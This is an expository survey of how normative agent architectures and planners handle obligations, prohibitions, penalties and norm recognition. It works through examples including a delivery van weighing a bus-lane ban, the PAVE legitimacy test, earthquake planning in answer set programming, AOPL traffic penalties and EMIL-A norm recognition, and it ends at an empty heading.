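The n-BDI architecture ("n" for "normative") gives every belief, desire and norm a degree between 0 and 1. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, calculate the salience of a norm instance from two numbers. With equal weights, the calculation is:

salience = (activation + compliance) / 2

Activation is the average of three degrees: how certain the agent is that the norm's activation condition holds, how certain it is that the norm has not expired, and how much weight it gives the general norm. Compliance measures the agent's motivation. For an "egoist" agent, compliance is 1 if the agent has any desire for what the norm requires, and 0 otherwise.

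This formula works for obligations but not for prohibitions, because it would give the highest score to a ban on something the agent wants to do. The van's norm must therefore be expressed as an obligation to stay in the ordinary lane. If all three degrees are 0.9 and the agent has no desire to stay there, the salience is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45.

The agent then builds a graph of its norms and the relevant beliefs, with positive links between items that support each other and negative links between items that conflict. It divides the items into an accepted set and a rejected set, keeping supporting items together and conflicting items apart as far as possible. The agent's beliefs support the van's obligation and nothing conflicts with it, so the agent accepts it.

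An agent that accepts a norm may still violate it. The obligation only becomes a desire of strength 0.45 to stay in the ordinary lane. If the agent's desire to be on time has a strength of 0.8, its planner could still choose the bus lane. If there were also a permission for urgent deliveries with a salience of 0.95, the link between the two norms would have a weight of 1 − (0.45 + 0.95) = −0.4, which would favour accepting only one of them.

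Coherence suits an agent that isn't sure which norms apply, because evidence that a norm has expired weakens the norm's place in the graph. It is less useful for deciding when a violation is worthwhile. The agent's desires affect the graph only through the compliance score, and the egoist formula doesn't include the fine or the camera. Criado and colleagues allow other formulas, but the designer has to set the weights in advance, and the paper contains no evaluation.

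### Counting violations when the agent may be wrong

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the total weight of the norms it violates. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) The agent weighs only norms, so the van's designer would have to make punctuality a norm too. If punctuality has a weight of 40 and the bus-lane ban 100, the agent stays in the traffic whatever the camera's detection rate.

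The logic separates the best decision given the facts from the best decision given the agent's beliefs. Suppose the ban ends at 7 p.m. and the van's clock is an hour fast. At 6:30 the agent believes the ban is over, so taking the lane appears to violate nothing and is "subjectively optimal". But taking the lane actually violates a norm with a weight of 100, while waiting would violate one with a weight of 40, so waiting is "objectively optimal".

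An agent can also be unsure of the facts rather than mistaken about them. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a driverless car must move right if an emergency vehicle approaches (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching but not whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right would violate the norm with weight 2, while staying violates the one with weight 1. The car therefore stays, which is the wrong decision if there is no cyclist. Because it uses the worst case instead of an average, a 1% chance of a cyclist has the same effect as a 99% chance.

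One remedy is to write the norms in terms of the agent's beliefs. The car is required to move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two kinds of optimum coincide if the agent's beliefs settle every norm in this way and are true. A program can then quickly translate the decision into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist, although hard cases can take a long time to solve. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation.

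However, norms about beliefs can hide a mistake. If the car wrongly believes that there is no cyclist, the rewritten norms require it to move right. By doing so it violates none of them, even if it hits the cyclist. The designer would need another norm about how carefully the car must look for cyclists.

### Testing whether a violation is legitimate

All the rules so far weigh something against something else. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, instead let an agent break a rule only if the violation passes a test of legitimacy. Their agents are characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model with a memory and a daily plan. The model scores the legitimacy of a violation from 1 to 100 using three criteria:

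- Necessity: would compliance cause real harm?
- Proportionality: is the violation as small as possible?
- No alternative: is there a lawful action with the same outcome?

If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must comply, however large the benefit or small the risk. The van stays in the traffic at both detection rates because a late parcel isn't serious harm. A van carrying medicine that a patient needed within minutes could pass the first criterion. It would still have to leave the bus lane once past the jam, and it could not use the lane at all if a side street were just as fast.

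Yehia and colleagues tested the design in three traffic scenarios, with five runs of each. These results are for GPT-4o, the best of the four models they used, all of which are now old:

| Measure | PAVE | PAVE without the legitimacy threshold | Ordinary generative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks traffic rules to escape a fire | 81% | Not reported | 12% |
| Breaks unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
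| Obeys a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copies jaywalkers when late for a meeting | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The threshold clearly matters for jaywalking and unrelated violations, but the difference in escaping the fire comes from how the agents rated it. The ordinary agents rated the fire at only 29 out of 100 for importance, about the same as a red light, and some queued at the crossing. PAVE, which records the severity of a hazard separately, rated the same fire at 87. Thirty people who judged excerpts from the runs gave PAVE an average of 5.8 out of 7 for plausibility, against 3.4 for the ordinary agents.

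Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each property in only one type of scenario and included no disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities. The threshold is an instruction in a prompt, so it works only as far as the model follows it.

The five rules give these decisions for the van:

| Rule | Detection at 0.3 | Detection at 0.5 | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured strategy | Complies | Complies | The repair matters more than punctuality |
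| Expected value | Violates | Complies | A gain of 40 against an expected sanction of 30 or 50 |
| n-BDI, egoist | Violates if the planner follows the stronger desire | The same | A desire of 0.8 against one of 0.45 |
| Weighted violations | Complies | Complies | A weight of 100 against one of 40 |
| PAVE | Complies | Complies | A late parcel is not an emergency |

### Does a sanction become a price?

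If an agent complies only when it expects to lose more from the fine than it gains from the violation, the fine works like a price, and anyone who can afford it may break the rule. Suppose a second delivery company is so rich that a fine of 100 matters to it only as much as 50 matters to the first. Even at a detection rate of 0.5, its expected loss is 25, so its vans always use the bus lane and the ban restrains only the poorer company.

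For some norms, it may be acceptable for an agent to commit a violation whenever it gains more than the expected fine. Suppose each van in the bus lane delays passengers by an amount worth 60, and the camera catches 30% of vans. A fine of 200 then makes the expected payment equal to the harm, so a company that still profits has, on average, paid for the delay it caused. This reasoning fails when money can't make up for the harm, as when an agent evacuates people into a flooded area. It also requires an authority that sets fines according to harm. In the lane simulation, an authority seeking the highest profit would have chosen to miss 97% of violations.

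Sanctions that remove options, such as suspending a licence, are harder to offset with the gains from a violation. *Norms in Law and Economics* discusses guilt and esteem as incentives for following norms, and a designer could add similar incentives to an agent's calculation. These would make violations less attractive, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh them. PAVE avoids this problem because no benefit can make up for a low legitimacy score. Internalised compliance, in which an agent follows a norm for its own sake, also avoids it.

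### Do sanctions and goals share a scale?

To compare a gain with a sanction, the agent has to measure both in the same units. This is easy for parcels and fines but not for injuries. Lopez y Lopez describes a robot lawnmower that must keep away from lakes but can avoid hitting a child only by turning towards a lake. It should clearly turn, and people can see this without measuring the child and the lawnmower in the same units.

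Adding up weights can produce the wrong choice. Suppose a designer gives the norm against injuring people a weight of 10, and the agent can obey it only by breaking eleven minor norms with a weight of 1 each. An agent that minimises the total weight of the norms it breaks would injure someone. Raising the first weight to 12 prevents this, but then the designer is ranking the norms, as N-2APL does from the start. A reasonable compromise is to rank a few vital norms above everything else and use weights for the rest.

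### Are undetected violations free?

Under the expected-value rule, an agent with a zero probability of detection expects no sanction, so it violates the norm for any gain. The agent also has to estimate the probability correctly. If the van assumes 0.3 when the true rate is 0.5, it takes the bus lane and loses 10 on average. Reasoned imitators make the problem worse, since one unpunished violation can lead others to copy it.

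One way to deter violations is better monitoring. Halpern, Kash and Logan designed systems that pay agents in tokens to watch one another. The tokens come from fees for using the system's services rather than from fines, which agents may escape by leaving and returning under a new identity. In some cases, this produces perfect monitoring, so no agent has a reason to violate the norms. The other way is to treat the violation itself as a loss, even if nobody detects it. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, breaking the bus-lane ban counts as a loss of 100 whether or not a camera is there.

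### Who decides that it is an emergency?

A PAVE agent's motive for breaking a rule and its score for the violation's legitimacy come from the same model. The agent sets its legitimacy threshold from its character description, and risk-takers get lower thresholds than cautious characters, so the agents most inclined to break rules need the lowest scores to do so. Yehia and colleagues want this variation because personality affects how people treat rules. That makes sense in a simulation of human behaviour, but a delivery company would want the same threshold in every van.

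An outside authority can correct the agent's judgement. During the fire, PAVE agents usually obeyed the traffic officers even when their own scores would have allowed a violation. But Yehia and colleagues count this obedience as a success in every case and did not test cases where an officer is wrong. People can also review decisions afterwards. In 94% of the violations during the fire, the agent named the rule it had broken in its written justification. A reviewer can check that statement against the facts, although the same model wrote it and made the decision.

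A designer could also require confirmation from something the agent doesn't control, such as a fire alarm or an emergency code from a dispatcher. This would stop the van from declaring its own emergencies, but it would also limit the van to emergencies that someone had foreseen. Designers face the same problem when they try to write every exception into the rule.

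## How does an agent plan under obligations and prohibitions?

An agent plans under norms by building sequences of actions, working out which norms each sequence would activate, fulfil and violate, and comparing the results. An agent with a plan library can choose only among sequences its programmer wrote. Even ν-BDI, which simulates its plans before ranking them, has this limit. A planner builds sequences from single actions, so it can find ones that nobody wrote, but it has far more sequences to search.

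The agent's own actions also change which norms apply. For example, the delivery robot activated the duty to sound a warning when it went into the ward's doorway, where it got stuck. Pardo and Straßer, in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, argue that an agent should consider norms before it starts to act, because if it revises its goals only while acting, it may carry out just part of a plan and so commit a foreseeable violation. Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, point out that planning helps fully compliant agents avoid violations in advance and helps agents that accept some violations foresee the consequences.

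### Norms as part of a planning problem

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, add norms to STRIPS, a classic planning language in which every action has conditions and effects. Their planning problem is P = (FL, Δ, A, G, N):

- FL is the set of fluents, which are facts that can change, such as whether a camp has water.
- Δ contains the fluents that are true at the start.
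- A is the set of actions. Each has conditions, effects and a duration. The conditions must stay true until the action ends, and the effects appear only then.
- G is the set of goals. Each has requirements and a value.
- N is the set of norms. Each has a type (obligation or prohibition), an action that activates it, an action that it requires or forbids, a deadline and a penalty cost.

The agent can carry out several actions at once if their conditions and effects don't contradict each other. A sequence counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. The value of a plan π is:

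Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

The first sum adds the values of the goals that the plan achieves, and the second adds the penalties for the norm instances that it violates. Compliance by itself adds nothing to a plan's score, and a plan's length does not lower it.

In the example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. It can earn 25 by running a hospital, which needs medics, water and medicine, and 18 by organising a survivors' camp, which needs a secure area and a shelter. The medics and the water are there from the start. Two norms apply:

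- After detecting a shock, the agent must not start building a shelter for 3 time units. A violation costs 5.
- After detecting poison in the water, the agent must stop the supply within 2 time units. A violation costs 10.

In one good plan, the agent detects a shock (1 time unit), evacuates the area (5), secures it (3) and builds the shelter (4), fetching medicine along the way. Construction starts at time 9, after the ban on building, which runs from time 1 to time 4, so the plan achieves both goals without a violation and scores 25 + 18 = 43.

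Shams and colleagues report two other plans. One only runs the hospital and scores 25. The other achieves both goals but violates the building ban twice, because each detection of a shock creates a separate instance of the ban. This second plan scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.

The published definitions don't allow a camp. The agent can evacuate the area only after it has detected a shock, but it can build only if no shock has been detected, and no action undoes a detection. The program printed in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* omits the condition on building, which is why it finds plans with a shelter. Under the definitions as written, the best score would be 25.

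These numbers can also lead the agent to keep supplying poisoned water to a hospital. Suppose it detects poison before it has started to fetch medicine. If it stops the water on time, the hospital will never have water and medicine together, because no action turns the water back on. If it leaves the water running, it gains 25 and loses 10, so it leaves the water running. Any penalty above 25 would prevent this, but the agent could still avoid the duty by never testing the water, since only detecting poison activates the norm. To prevent that too, the designer would have to make detection happen automatically instead of leaving it as an action the agent can skip.

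A goal also counts as achieved if its requirements hold for a single moment, so a hospital that has water and medicine for one time unit is worth the full 25. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* extends this work to goals with temporal properties, which a designer could use to require that the hospital stay open.

### Finding the plans with a solver

Shams and colleagues translate the problem into answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution instead of how to find one. A solver then returns "answer sets", which are consistent sets of facts that satisfy the description.

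The translation works as follows:

1. For every action and time step, the solver may start the action or not.
2. Rules carry facts forward from one step to the next and apply the effects of each action when it ends.
3. Other rules create a norm instance when its activating action ends, then mark the instance as fulfilled or violated.
4. Constraints remove sequences in which an action's conditions fail, incompatible actions overlap or no goal is achieved.
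5. An optimisation statement selects the answer sets with the highest utility.

The full edition proves that every answer set represents a plan and that every plan has an answer set. But the designer must first set a maximum plan length, which Shams and colleagues found by experiment. The earthquake program stops at time 13, just long enough to detect a shock, evacuate, secure and build. With a limit of 12, the solver would correctly return the hospital alone as the best available plan.

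Shams and colleagues evaluate their program only on the earthquake scenario and give no running times. They call the program a proof of concept. In their design, the agent also replans when something unexpected interrupts it, starting from the new state with its current goals and norms, but they have not implemented this part.

### Adjusting a plan or generating one

A planner can also start from an existing plan and decide only how to carry it out. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (2011), Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues represent such a plan as a tree. To set up a refugee camp, for example, an agent must gather intelligence, clear the area, and build the camp and its roads. The tree lets the agent either clear the area itself or pay someone else to do it, and doesn't specify the location.

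Norms here restrict the details of an action, such as its location. An obligation to clear the area at certain coordinates means that if the agent clears an area, it must be that one, but the agent doesn't have to clear any. Each action can add or remove norms, so where the agent acts in the first step may limit its choices in later steps.

The agent searches the tree by repeatedly extending the partial plan with the highest utility so far. At each action, it considers every combination of applicable norms that it could obey, and discards any combination whose norms contradict each other. Obeying norms adds utility, while violating them, taking actions and using permissions can reduce it. Ten applicable norms produce 1,024 combinations for a single action, so the search is exponential in the worst case.

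Oren and colleagues tested this on a bomb-clearing agent in a grid. The agent earned 10 points for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It lost 1 for moving onto a dangerous bomb and 100 for setting off an explosion too close. When dangerous bombs surrounded the agent, a fully compliant version stayed where it was. The norm-aware version stepped onto one bomb, exploded the bomb on the opposite side from two squares away and was then free to move. The two versions behaved differently only in this situation and similar ones at the edges of the grid, so the norm-aware agent did only slightly better in random worlds. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action.

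In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) instead generates plans from single actions, as Shams and colleagues do. Norms restrict the states that a plan can pass through. Panagiotidi implements them either as constraints on the whole path or as extra facts and rules in the domain description. The test case is an agent that delivers pizzas under traffic laws, and the planner also runs inside the BDI language 2APL.

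This design includes contrary-to-duty obligations, which Panagiotidi calls repair norms, and the planner looks for the most profitable plan that also fulfils them. In Shams and colleagues' model, a violation only subtracts a penalty from the plan's value, and they assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends. Without that assumption, an agent could activate an obligation in its last step and finish before the deadline.

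Shams and colleagues object that an earlier version of Panagiotidi's planner checks the norms after every action, which requires a lot of computation at each step, and calculates utility step by step instead of for the whole plan. They give no measurements of how much slower this is.

### A policy language with penalties

In these planners, a norm's penalty is a number that the designer assigns. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use such penalties to compare unlawful plans, but they write the norms in the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which also handles exceptions. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed AOPL in 2008. Its rules state whether an action is permitted and whether the agent is obliged to take it or avoid it.

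As in defeasible logic, rules are either strict or defeasible (marked by the word "normally"), and the designer can rank one defeasible rule above another. For example, the traffic policy normally permits driving through a green light, but the rule against speeding overrides this permission. An agent can violate either kind of rule, because "strict" describes only when a rule applies.

AOPL also distinguishes actions that the policy explicitly permits from those it doesn't mention. In 2023, Charles Harders and Daniela Inclezan used this distinction to define three modes of behaviour:

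| Mode | Allows violations? | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | The highest share of explicitly permitted actions | The shortest plan |
| Normal | No | The shortest plan | The highest share of explicitly permitted actions |
| Risky | Yes | The shortest plan | None |

The risky mode is for emergencies, but it treats all violations alike. If two plans have the same number of steps, the agent has no reason to prefer the less harmful one.

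Tummala and Inclezan therefore add statements of the form "penalty(r, p)", which assign p penalty points to each step where the agent violates rule r. A Python program translates the policy into ASP, and the solver adds up the points. Two new modes replace the old ones. In non-emergency mode, the agent minimises penalties first and then time, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. Non-emergency mode is less strict than the old normal mode because it still produces a plan when every route to the goal violates a rule.

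### Three routes across town

The traffic example is set in a small town with fourteen numbered locations. Each violation carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points. The penalty is 3 points for entering a closed street, ignoring pedestrians who are crossing, running a red light, or driving at least 20 mph over the limit.

An agent at location 6 has to reach location 1. Three of its possible plans have four steps each, so the risky mode treats them as equal. If the agent commits no other violations, the points are:

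| Route | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | Ignores pedestrians | 3 |
| 6, 8, 7, 2, 1, with the last stretch at 65 mph | Enters a closed street (3) and exceeds a 45 mph limit by 20 mph (3) | 6 |
| 6, 8, 7, 2, 1, with the last stretch at 45 mph | Enters a closed street | 3 |

The points correctly separate the second route from the third. But driving at pedestrians scores no worse than entering a closed street, and better than entering a closed street and then speeding. If the first route also includes a red light, its total rises to 6, which only equals the second's. The scale has no number above 3, so it can't show that one of these violations might kill someone.

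Tummala and Inclezan repair this by raising the penalty for violations that endanger pedestrians or people near a stopped school bus to 50 points, then adding a constraint that rejects every plan containing a 50-point violation. The higher penalty alone would not be enough, because in emergency mode the agent considers penalties only when choosing between plans that take the same time. Without the constraint, it would accept 50 points to arrive slightly sooner. With the constraint, the 50 is never added to a plan's total and only labels the rules that the agent can't break. In effect, these few norms are regimented inside the agent, which can still violate the others.

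A strict ban would leave the agent without a plan if every option endangered someone. For such dilemmas, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the ban with an instruction to minimise 50-point violations before considering time or other penalties.

### What the experiments found

Tummala and Inclezan compared their framework with the older one on the traffic town and on a nine-room building. In the building, the agent has to reach a room through locked and one-way doors, and some rooms may be on fire or contaminated. One rule forbids entering a burning room without protective equipment. The times below are ranges across scenarios and modes, with each measurement averaged over ten runs.

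| Domain | Scenarios | Penalty framework | Older framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 14 | 0.2 to 0.4 seconds | 2.3 to 3.4 seconds |
| Traffic, six possible speeds | 10 | 3.6 to 5.5 seconds | 0.6 to 1.8 seconds |
| Traffic, eleven possible speeds | 3 | 12.6 to 18.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.2 seconds |

In the rooms, both frameworks found plans of the same length, but the new one was faster. Tummala and Inclezan think the older one was slower because it calculates more complicated measures, such as the percentage of permitted actions. In traffic, the new framework was slower because it also has to find a good speed for each stretch of road. The older framework accepts any speed that doesn't add a step, so a lawful agent might drive at 5 mph where the limit is 25.

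The older risky mode found shorter plans in six of the thirteen traffic scenarios because it didn't stop for pedestrians or school buses. In one of these scenarios, the agent had to drive from location 6 to location 4 while people were crossing at location 5. The older agent drove to location 5 at 65 mph and continued at 15 mph without stopping. The new agent drove there at 85 mph, stopped, and continued at 45 mph. It arrived sooner despite stopping, taking 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 of the framework's time units, compared with 5 + 15 = 20 for the older agent.

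That plan is better by the framework's measures, but in it the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. The policy protects pedestrians only through the duty to stop, so speeding towards them counts as an ordinary 3-point violation. Tummala and Inclezan support their claim of higher plan quality with examples like this one and don't report a quality score across the scenarios.

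### Who sets the penalties?

Tummala and Inclezan expect ethics and domain experts to set the penalties, and their 3-point scale is only an illustration. Whoever controls the agent also decides whether the situation is an emergency, which can matter more than any single penalty. On a trip from location 6 to location 10, the non-emergency agent takes 67 time units and violates nothing. The emergency agent takes 30 time units and collects 15 penalty points from five violations, which it would have accepted even to save a single time unit.

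A time limit would often be a better instruction. Tummala and Inclezan mention a mode in which the agent must arrive by a certain time and otherwise minimises penalties. With a limit of 67 units, the agent could make the same trip lawfully.

The right penalties also depend on their purpose. Tummala and Inclezan want the framework to guide agents in emergencies and to help policymakers simulate how people respond to rules. A car's penalties should reflect how much harm each violation does, while a simulated driver's should reflect what drivers try to avoid, such as fines, and would have to allow for the chance of not getting caught. If both used the same penalties, the car would also give little weight to a rule that drivers ignore because nobody enforces it.

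### What a total can hide

Adding penalty points can give very different plans the same total. A total of 6 could mean entering a closed street and speeding, or ignoring pedestrians and running a red light. Without the extra constraint, seventeen 3-point violations would count as worse than endangering a pedestrian, even with the worst penalty raised to 50.

The total also depends on how the designer divides the roads on the map. The penalty for speeding applies at each step, so speeding down a long road adds a penalty of 3 points if the map shows it as one stretch and 9 if the map divides it into three. The time counted for the road also increases with the number of stretches, because the time units for each stretch depend on the car's speed but not on the distance.

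One safeguard is to record which rule the agent broke, at which step and for how many points, as the penalty framework does, so a person can see what makes up a total before approving a plan. Another is to compare violations by severity before adding up penalties. *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning* ranks obligations by how serious it is to violate them. Its agents try to avoid critical failures and to limit the number of failures at a given level, and contrary-to-duty obligations specify how to reduce the damage when a violation occurs. The method is designed for teams that act under uncertainty, whereas the penalty framework plans for one agent whose actions always have the expected effects.

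### How cost grows with plan length

If an agent has b choices at each of n steps, it has bⁿ possible sequences. A car driving a fixed route of six stretches has 46,656 possible combinations of speeds if it can choose among six speeds on each stretch, and about 1.8 million if it can choose among eleven. Letting it choose the route adds more. A solver can rule out many combinations together, so its running time grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Still, in the ten smaller traffic scenarios, going from six speeds to eight raised the average running time in non-emergency mode from 4.2 to 9.0 seconds.

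Tummala and Inclezan later made the solver ignore rules about actions that the agent can't physically take at a given step, such as stopping at a place where it isn't. This cut the times to 2.6–3.4 seconds with six speeds and 4.5–6.0 seconds with eleven. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 100 metres in five seconds, so the agent could plan a trip before leaving but could not safely wait for a new plan when someone steps into the road. The penalty framework's longest traffic plan had only six steps, and no policy had more than about a dozen rules.

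## How does an agent recognise a norm and come to adopt it?

An agent recognises a norm by finding evidence that others require a behaviour, not just that they practise it. It adopts the norm by making compliance one of its own goals. Most of the architectures so far skip recognition because a designer or an organisation gives the agent its norms. An agent that joins a group with unwritten norms has to work them out for itself.

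Suppose a service robot starts work in a railway station where people stand on the right of the escalator. It could go through four steps:

| Step | What the robot acquires |
|---|---|
| Noticing a regularity | A record that nearly everyone stands on the right |
| Believing that it is a norm | The belief that people must stand on the right |
| Adopting the norm | The goal of standing on the right |
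| Internalising it | Compliance without weighing up sanctions each time |

Not every regularity is a norm. Most passengers carry umbrellas on a wet morning, but nobody requires them to. Villata and six co-authors note that when an individual is alone in an environment, the patterns of behaviour it produces are habits, not norms. An agent that merely imitates others copies a behaviour without first working out whether it is a norm, so it would learn to carry an umbrella as readily as it would learn the escalator rule.

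### Normative beliefs and reasons to adopt a norm

The cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi developed the account of norms in the mind that several of these designs use. It separates normative beliefs from normative goals. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, distinguish three normative beliefs:

- The main belief: there is a norm that requires, forbids or permits something.
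- The belief of pertinence: the norm applies to a certain set of agents, which may include this one.
- The enforcement belief: compliance brings rewards, or violation brings punishment.

The robot needs the first two beliefs to comply with the escalator norm as a norm. The third gives it a motive but isn't part of what makes the rule a norm.

A normative goal lasts only as long as the belief it is based on. Andrighetto and colleagues compare this to planning a day at the beach because you expect sun, and dropping the plan when the forecast changes. Likewise, the robot drops its goal of standing on the right if it learns that the norm no longer exists.

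A normative belief doesn't produce a goal by itself. The agent also needs a reason, which can be of three kinds:

- Instrumental: compliance helps the agent achieve something else it wants, such as avoiding complaints.
- Cooperative: the agent shares the norm's purpose, such as letting people in a hurry get past.
- Respect for the norm: the agent complies because it is a norm and norms should be obeyed.

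These reasons lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If people stop complaining, a robot with only the instrumental reason stops complying. If the station becomes so crowded that using both sides would move people faster, a robot with the cooperative reason has grounds to stand on the left. A robot that respects the norm as such stays on the right in both cases.

### How EMIL-A recognises a norm

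EMIL-A is an agent architecture from a European research project on how norms emerge. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, contrast it with BOID, which has no module for recognising norms. EMIL-A has three modules, for norm recognition, adoption and compliance. Another mechanism tracks each norm's salience, which is how active and important the norm seems to be in the group. EMIL-A stores its normative beliefs on a "normative board" in order of salience.

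Each input to the recognition module has four parts: the agent it came from, the action it concerns, the type of input and the agent that received it. The type can be an observed behaviour, a statement of fact, a request, a "deontic" (a message with "must", "must not" or "may") or an evaluation, such as "It is impolite not to answer." The module processes the input as follows:

1. If the norm is already on the board, the module updates its salience.
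2. If the norm is new and the input is a deontic or an evaluation, the module creates a candidate belief in working memory.
3. It then looks for confirmation, mainly from other agents' behaviour.
4. If the share of agents that comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves to the board.
5. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the module discards the candidate.

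Suppose the robot's threshold is 60% and a passenger tells it, "You must stand on the right." The message creates a candidate norm, which the robot accepts if seven of the next ten passengers stand on the right. If it didn't see enough passengers do so, it would forget the message. The robot would not form the belief from behaviour alone, even if all ten passengers stood on the right.

Requiring both kinds of evidence is reasonable because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains, a purely behavioural account of norms is hard to defend and normative beliefs alone can't support a norm. Under this rule, however, the robot can't detect a norm that everyone follows but nobody mentions. It also can't recognise a speed limit that most drivers break, because too few comply to reach the threshold.

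The adoption module receives the new belief and decides whether to create a normative goal. It uses an instrumental rule, under which the agent adopts another's goal if it believes this will improve its chances of achieving a goal it already has. The compliance module then carries out the normative goal, unless that goal has already been achieved or conflicts with a more important one. In either case, the module suspends the goal until conditions change.

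### Inferring norms from sanctions

An agent can also learn norms by watching what people get punished for. Prohibitions are easier to learn this way than obligations because the forbidden act comes just before the sanction, as when someone drops litter in a park and another visitor scolds them. To learn an obligation, the agent has to notice what someone failed to do, such as leave a tip at a restaurant.

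*Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) presents Obligation Norm Inference (ONI), an algorithm for identifying obligation norms. It uses association rule mining, which finds events that tend to occur together. In a simulated restaurant, an agent using ONI identified the tipping norm. The agent could also add, remove and modify norms while running, and adjust its own settings according to whether it had found a norm.

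A small example illustrates the evidence such an agent needs. Suppose it watches twelve diners:

| What the diner did | Diners | Scolded by the waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Tipped and ordered dessert | 5 | 0 |
| Did neither | 3 | 3 |
| Tipped but ordered no dessert | 2 | 0 |
| Ordered dessert but didn't tip | 2 | 2 |

If the agent has seen only the first eight diners, it can't tell whether the norm requires a tip or a dessert, because the scolded diners omitted both. The last four diners show that it requires a tip. Among all twelve, the waiter scolded all five who didn't tip, but only three of the five who skipped dessert, and those three hadn't tipped either. The agent therefore needs to see sanctions, similar cases without sanctions, and enough variety to distinguish between explanations.

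Inferring norms from sanctions also requires fairly consistent enforcement. If waiters scold only one non-tipper in five, an agent that accepts a norm only when most violations are punished will miss the tipping norm. If the agent lowers that threshold, it will infer more norms that don't exist.

The n-BDI architecture of Criado and colleagues has a recognition context, which identifies the general norms in the agent's surroundings, and a separate normative context, which determines which instances of those norms apply. Weak evidence for a general norm could lower the salience of its instances and so weaken the agent's desire to comply. EMIL-A's recognition module, by contrast, makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a norm exists before grading its importance.

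### How salience rises and falls

In the version that Andrighetto and colleagues tested, salience lies between 0 and 1 and changes at every step. The agent adds up the social cues around it, using weights based on psychological research:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent complies | +0.99 |
| The agent violates the norm | −0.99 |
| A neighbour complies | +0.33 |
| A neighbour violates the norm and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
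| A neighbour punishes a violation without explanation | +0.33 |
| A neighbour punishes a violation and states the norm | +0.99 |
| A neighbour sends a message stating the norm | +0.99 |

Punishments and messages count only if they come from agents that comply with the norm themselves. The agent scales the total before adding it to the norm's current salience.

Suppose an agent complies with a norm and sees three neighbours comply and two violate it unpunished. The total before scaling is 0.99 + 0.99 − 1.32 = 0.66. If a neighbour punishes one of the violators without explanation, the total rises to 1.65. If the punisher also states the norm, the total is 2.31. An explained punishment has more effect because the agent learns that the norm exists, as well as that violators can be punished.

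Salience affects compliance in three ways. An agent is slower to abandon a highly salient norm when enforcement weakens. If two norms conflict, it can follow the more salient one. High salience is also one of the conditions for internalising a norm.

### Do norm recognisers do better than imitators?

*Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013) compared norm recognisers with agents that copy the majority. The agents moved among four settings. Each setting offered two actions found only there and a third, such as standing in line, that was available in all four. The norm recognisers converged on the shared action, while the imitators never settled on a single action.

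The sociological modeller John Bradford later rebuilt this simulation. In *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*, he objects that the result seems to depend on having one universal action. The model in effect defines a norm as whatever action the settings share. It also treats standing in line as an alternative to the thing people are queuing for, so if everyone in every setting chose to queue, there would no longer be separate settings. Bradford also found the original definition of observed compliance ambiguous, because it could mean the number of agents or a percentage, in one setting or in all of them. Instead of any of these four versions, he used the share of compliance the agent has seen in a setting over time.

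In a related experiment, Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009) used a barrier to stop agents from moving between settings. They report in *Normal = Normative?* that norm recognisers could then form new norms regardless of which action was most frequent. An agent that copies the majority can't do this, because it has no beliefs about norms that could differ from what it sees.

Cecconi and colleagues tested recognition in a grid where each agent colours its cell red, black or grey. The agents have up to three goals: to minimise interference with the colours nearby, to imitate their neighbours and, for norm recognisers only, to use the colour that the most salient norm prescribes. The interference of each colour is:

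- Red: 2 × black cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- Black: 2 × red cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- Grey: 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

If an agent sees four red cells, three black and two grey, red scores 7.5, black 9.5 and grey 5.25, so grey interferes least.

Cecconi and colleagues ran each condition thirty times. Without norm recognisers, imitation led every run to a single colour. It could be any of the three, so some runs settled on one that caused more interference. As the share of recognisers rose, grey became more common, and more runs ended with two colours, one of them always grey.

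The two comparisons gave different results on convergence. Recognisers converged better than imitators when agents moved among settings, but in the coloured grid only the imitators always converged. In both, recognisers depended less than imitators on what the majority was doing. Both tests used simplified agents. In the coloured grid, only the recognition module guided decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents that could recognise a norm and decline to adopt it would produce the same result.

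### Adding internalisation

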